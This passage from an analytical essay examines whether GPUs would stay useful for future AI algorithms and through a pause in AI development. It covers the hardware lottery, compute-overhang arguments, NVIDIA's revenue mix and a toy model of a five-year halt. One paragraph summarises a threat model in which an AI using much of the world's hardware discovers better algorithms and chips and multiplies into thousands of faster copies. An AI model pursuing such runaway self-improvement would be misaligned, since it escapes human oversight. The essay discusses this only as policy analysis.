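| Four Graphcore IPUs | 22.7× |

The neurons need very little arithmetic, but every spike requires the program to access thousands of scattered places in memory. An IPU core suits this work because it can read its own on-chip memory equally quickly in any order. But adding more chips reduced the speed, which fell to 15.6 times with eight IPUs.

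In the 2023 result, the GPU simulated the patch faster than real time, and a newer card could probably do better. This gives some support to Byrnes's view, because simulating neurons should be harder than running a brain-like algorithm in a form that suits the chip. But the patch has less than a millionth of the neurons in a human brain, and a larger network would also need far more communication.

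Spiking language models have a different problem. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (Saunders, Ren and He, 2026) found that the best spiking model predicted text slightly worse than a Transformer trained with a tenth of the computation. As training progressed, about 36% of the neurons fired at a time, so too few of their outputs were zero for a GPU to save much work by skipping them. The penalty for using spikes fell by about a third as the researchers increased the computation 33-fold, but their largest comparison was tiny by industry standards. Unless that trend continues, companies have little reason to adopt spiking models on any chip.

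### The hardware lottery

Many of these candidates became practical only after researchers had adapted them to GPUs. Hooker calls this kind of selection the hardware lottery, in which ideas succeed partly because they suit the available machines. Neural networks were at a disadvantage for decades. Hooker points out that ordinary processors moved data too slowly for large matrix products, while the popular AI languages, LISP and Prolog, were good at handling logical rules.

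A Transformer can process all the tokens in a training text together, because the text is already complete, and learn to predict each one from those before it. Danieli and colleagues consider this parallel training a key reason why Transformers spread so fast, and recurrent networks have since almost disappeared from Google's training work. According to *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026), such an advantage grows because a design that trains efficiently attracts larger experiments, better software and more money, which make it harder for other designs to compete.

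Transformers also had merits apart from their speed on GPUs. Saunders and colleagues gave each type of model the same number of operations, which removes most of the advantage of running quickly on a GPU. The Transformer still predicted text better than RWKV, the recurrent design on which they based their spiking models. But that result covers one rival at a small scale, and other comparisons are less favourable. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) argues that ordinary language models trade some of what they could learn from their data for efficient use of GPUs. That trade-off made sense when text was plentiful and computing was scarce, but it could become a bad one if text runs short.

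Because of the hardware lottery, the historical record overstates how often existing hardware suits new ideas. Suppose researchers have 100 equally good ideas, of which 30 suit GPUs. If half of those 30 succeed but only 5% of the other 70 do, there will be 15 successes that suit GPUs and 3 or 4 that don't. A historian who looked only at the successes would find that about 80% of them suited GPUs, although only 30% of the original ideas did.

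The same process makes today's hardware more likely to carry over to future AI. Researchers still test most new ideas on GPUs and drop or reshape the ones that run slowly, as Danieli and colleagues did with recurrent networks. If that continues, GPUs should again suit about 80% of the successful algorithms in the example. That figure is the relevant one for someone who owns GPUs, while the 30% figure is relevant to whether GPUs could run the best possible algorithm.

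An algorithm that ran badly on GPUs could still get past this filter if it was good enough. Whether existing chips were still useful would depend on how much computing it needed. Suppose it could use only 1% of an H100's 16-bit arithmetic capacity. If each copy needed 10¹⁴ operations per second, Byrnes's figure before the extra cut, it would take about 10 H100s, and a cluster of 100,000 could run 10,000 copies. At the Metaculus forecasters' figure, each copy would take about 30,000 H100s, and the same cluster could run three.

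## Would hardware keep its value for AI through a pause in development?

Governments could also take away the chips' main use by halting AI development for several years. But many people who debate such a pause worry that the chips would be too useful when it ended.

Jeffrey Heninger described the concern in AI Impacts' 2023 *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* He imagined every country banning progress in AI for five years and then lifting the ban completely. Chips would keep improving during the ban, so AI companies could afterwards train models with far more computing power than before. AI would then improve extremely fast until it caught up with its old trend. Safety researchers would have less time to work with each new level of AI, and society would have less time to adjust, than if progress had been steady.

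The overhang is the computing power that builds up during a pause. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023) suggests measuring it by how much leading companies could scale up their training. It also discusses whether progress after a pause would catch up to where it would have been without one, or resume at its old rate.

The argument holds only if someone else pays for better chips while AI companies can't train new models, and those chips then suit AI training.

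### Overhangs in other technologies

Heninger looked for precedents in a database of 135 technologies and products, most with figures for cost and output, and in 21 case studies of technological progress. He searched several hundred graphs for steady growth followed by an interruption from outside the technology and then rapid catching up, but found no good example.

The closest case was the land speed record. Nobody broke it between 1939 and 1947 because of the Second World War and its aftermath, and it rose little until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers developed jet engines for military aircraft. A jet-powered car took the record in 1963, and speeds rose very quickly for two years, nearly returning to the old trend, before stalling again.

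Progress in optical cables and particle accelerators also slowed and then caught up, but technical problems caused those delays. One generation of cables needed three new developments to work together. The US ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933 was imposed from outside the industry, but Heninger could not find production costs for the years before and after it. Americans drank less after the ban than before it, so consumption gives no sign that alcohol had suddenly become cheaper to make.

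Readers suggested looking at the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s, after which the United States built an enormous wartime fleet. Heninger found the tonnage data too unreliable to use. He also thought that the size of a navy depends mostly on the international situation.

Heninger offers several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. For example, scientists halted recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, and strict guidelines then replaced the halt. Investors and students move to other fields during a ban. A ban also reduces demand for whatever the technology depends on. Record-breaking cars made up almost none of the market for jet engines, so engine makers carried on without them. But AI is one of the largest markets for GPUs and the only one for TPUs, so a ban on AI would reduce demand for both.

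A reader commenting on AI Impacts' post reasonably objects that most technologies are held back by the difficulty of improving them, whereas AI may be held back by computing power, which would keep getting cheaper. The post also describes only a few interruptions that came from outside, so the lack of precedents may mostly reflect how rare such pauses are. The one partial success, the jet car, used an engine that other customers had paid for and that worked well in its new role.

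### Would anyone still buy the chips?

The August 2023 post *Against "argument from overhang risk"* develops the point about demand, arguing that a pause would reduce investment in chip research, chip production, data centres and AI research, and that fewer people would enter the field. Some of that work has to happen in sequence, so companies could not make up for all of it at once when the pause ended. The post also argues that an overhang does harm only if companies can use it up very quickly. If the last stage before superhuman AI would take only a couple of years anyway, safety researchers would lose much time only if companies used up the overhang within months.

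A commenter replied that NVIDIA also makes graphics cards for games, and that people would keep buying chips to run existing models. Another pointed out that chip makers plan years ahead, so their research spending would not fall immediately. A third thought the answer depended on the type of pause, and that limiting only the largest training runs would leave about 90% of the overhang problem in place.

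The first commenter estimated that a three-year pause would let the same money buy 64 times as much computing power, assuming three new generations of cards, each four times better. That is much faster than the historical trend. Del Sozzo and colleagues' figures imply that 16-bit speed per dollar doubles about every two years, or grows 2.8 times in three years. The commenter then multiplied the 64 by another 64 for better algorithms and by 8 for higher spending, for a total of about 32,000. Even if the other two factors are right, using the historical trend for hardware reduces the total to about 1,400.

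*Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects a related argument that AI companies should advance quickly so that the best models always need most of the world's computing power, leaving no spare hardware for a sudden jump. The supplement calls this suicidal, because nobody yet knows how to make such AI safe. It adds that an AI using much of the world's hardware might discover better algorithms and chip designs, and thousands of much faster AIs could soon follow. If training needs more computing power than running the finished model, finishing training also frees hardware for many copies.

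Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used the overhang argument in 2023 to justify moving fast. According to the supplement, this was insincere because he then rushed to build far more computing hardware, but that is a criticism of Altman more than of the argument. The supplement's other points are stronger and show that an overhang can arise without a pause. They also depend on a good deal of carry-over, since the new AIs would at first have to run on chips that companies had bought for the old ones.

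### From gamers to data centres

NVIDIA's accounts show how much the answer about demand has changed since AlexNet.

| Period | Total revenue | Games and PCs | Data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2012 | $4.0 billion | $2.5 billion (64%) | Under $0.9 billion (22%) |
| Quarter to October 2025 | $57.0 billion | $4.3 billion (8%) | $51.2 billion (90%) |
| Quarter to October 2026 | $115.8 billion | Up to $8.2 billion (7%) | $107.6 billion (93%) |

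The first row comes from NVIDIA's annual report. Its figure for games and PCs covers the whole segment that sold GeForce cards, including some licence fees and other products. The $0.9 billion covers professional graphics cards as well as the Tesla cards used for computing, so data centres brought in less. NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Annual and Fourth Quarter Fiscal Year 2013 Results* does not give GeForce's revenue for the following year, but attributes most of the growth in GPU sales to GeForce GTX cards. NVIDIA sold its first Kepler chips to gamers, according to its annual report for that year.

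The 2025 figures are from TweakTown's *NVIDIA's GeForce RTX and RTX AI PC revenue hits $4.3 billion*, and the 2026 totals are from NVIDIA. By 2026 NVIDIA was reporting all revenue outside data centres as "Edge Computing", according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), so games account for at most $8.2 billion.

If AI development had stopped in 2012, NVIDIA would have lost almost nothing and continued to improve its GPUs for games, because AI was a very small part of the GPU market. Today, a ban on AI chip sales would remove most of NVIDIA's revenue.

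The commenter is still partly right, because games could pay for new GPUs, though not at the present rate of development. At $8.2 billion a quarter, NVIDIA's remaining business would bring in about $33 billion a year, 13 times as much as the GeForce segment did in the year to January 2012. NVIDIA spent only $1.15 billion on research in the year it launched its Kepler GPUs (NVIDIA, 2013). But at the company's average gross margin of about 75%, the remaining business would earn about $6.1 billion a quarter before operating expenses, less than the company's current operating expenses of $9.2 billion.

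Chips made for games would also be less useful for AI than they were in 2012, because gaming cards lack the high-bandwidth memory and fast chip-to-chip links that large models now need.

Inference could sustain much more of the market, but nobody outside NVIDIA can say exactly how much, because the company does not report training and inference sales separately (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*).

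### A simple model of a five-year halt

A rough calculation can show how much these differences matter:

usable computing power after *T* years = surviving old chips × suitability + new chips × suitability

Suitability is the share of a chip's capacity that AI developers could use after the halt. The calculation sets the capacity of all AI chips at the start to 1 and compares two kinds of five-year halt. In one, governments stop only frontier training (the training of the most capable models), while in the other they also end sales of AI chips.

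| Assumption | Only frontier training stops | AI chip sales also stop |
|---|---|---|
| Old chips failing each year | 9% | 9% |
| Suitability of old chips | 80% | 80% |
| Yearly spending on new chips | Same as before the halt | 7.6% of that, on gaming and similar chips |
| Time for speed per dollar to double | 2 years | 4 years |
| Suitability of new chips | 80% | 30% |

The failure rate is the pessimistic estimate based on Meta's H100s, and it leaves 62% of the old chips working after five years. New chips are assumed not to fail. The 7.6% is NVIDIA's other revenue divided by its data-centre revenue. The suitability figures are guesses, and the lower one allows for gaming cards' weaker memory and weaker links between cards.

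For its starting rate of production, the model assumes that chips from the last year before the halt provide half of the starting capacity. That share is probably a little low, since NVIDIA's data-centre revenue rose 110% in the latest year and the chips also improved.

If only training stops, the new chips add 0.71, 1.00, 1.41, 2.00 and 2.83 in successive years, or 7.95 in total. Usable computing power is then 0.62 × 0.8 + 7.95 × 0.8 = 6.9, almost seven times the starting capacity. If chip sales also stop, gaming chips add only 0.33 over the five years, and usable computing power is 0.62 × 0.8 + 0.33 × 0.3 = 0.6, less than AI developers had when the halt began.

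The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Only frontier training stops | AI chip sales also stop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9 | 0.6 |
| No old chips fail | 7.2 | 0.9 |
| All old chips fail | 6.4 | 0.1 |
| Suitability of all chips halves | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| New chips stop improving | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Spending on new chips is 80% lower | 1.8 | 0.5 |

The result depends most on whether customers keep buying AI chips. Suitability would have to fall from 80% to about 7% to reduce usable computing power as much as ending sales does. An algorithm could run that badly on GPUs, but most candidates researchers are now testing run better or can be adapted. How long old chips last hardly matters if production continues, but if sales stop, they provide more than 80% of the remaining usable computing power.

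How quickly production stopped would matter too. According to secwatch.observer, NVIDIA's supply commitments have risen from $279 billion to $390 billion. The new total is more than three times its current annual cost of sales, though many of the commitments are presumably for future growth, and a government could override the contracts. If AI chip production continued for one year after a sales ban was announced, usable computing power at the end would be about 1.2 instead of 0.6.

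The model probably overstates the jump after a training-only halt, because it counts every usable chip as available for training. Customers who bought chips during the halt would still be using them to run existing models, so AI companies would have to outbid them or give up some of their own inference business. Some of the new chips would also be designed for inference, like Google's TPU 8i, and be less suitable for training.

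After a ban on sales, by contrast, many of the old chips might be idle, but buying new ones would take time. Companies that stack HBM or package large AI chips might have closed or converted their lines, and any new design would take years.

The pacing proposals of 2026 are much closer to the training halt, because they would slow AI development without stopping chip production. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggests that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Under the model's assumptions, total AI chip capacity would grow by only about 15% in 90 days, so a single wait would create very little overhang. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed limits on AI's abilities that companies could pass only after showing adequate safeguards. If companies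 spent years at one of those limits while customers kept buying chips to run existing models, the overhang could become as large as in the training halt.
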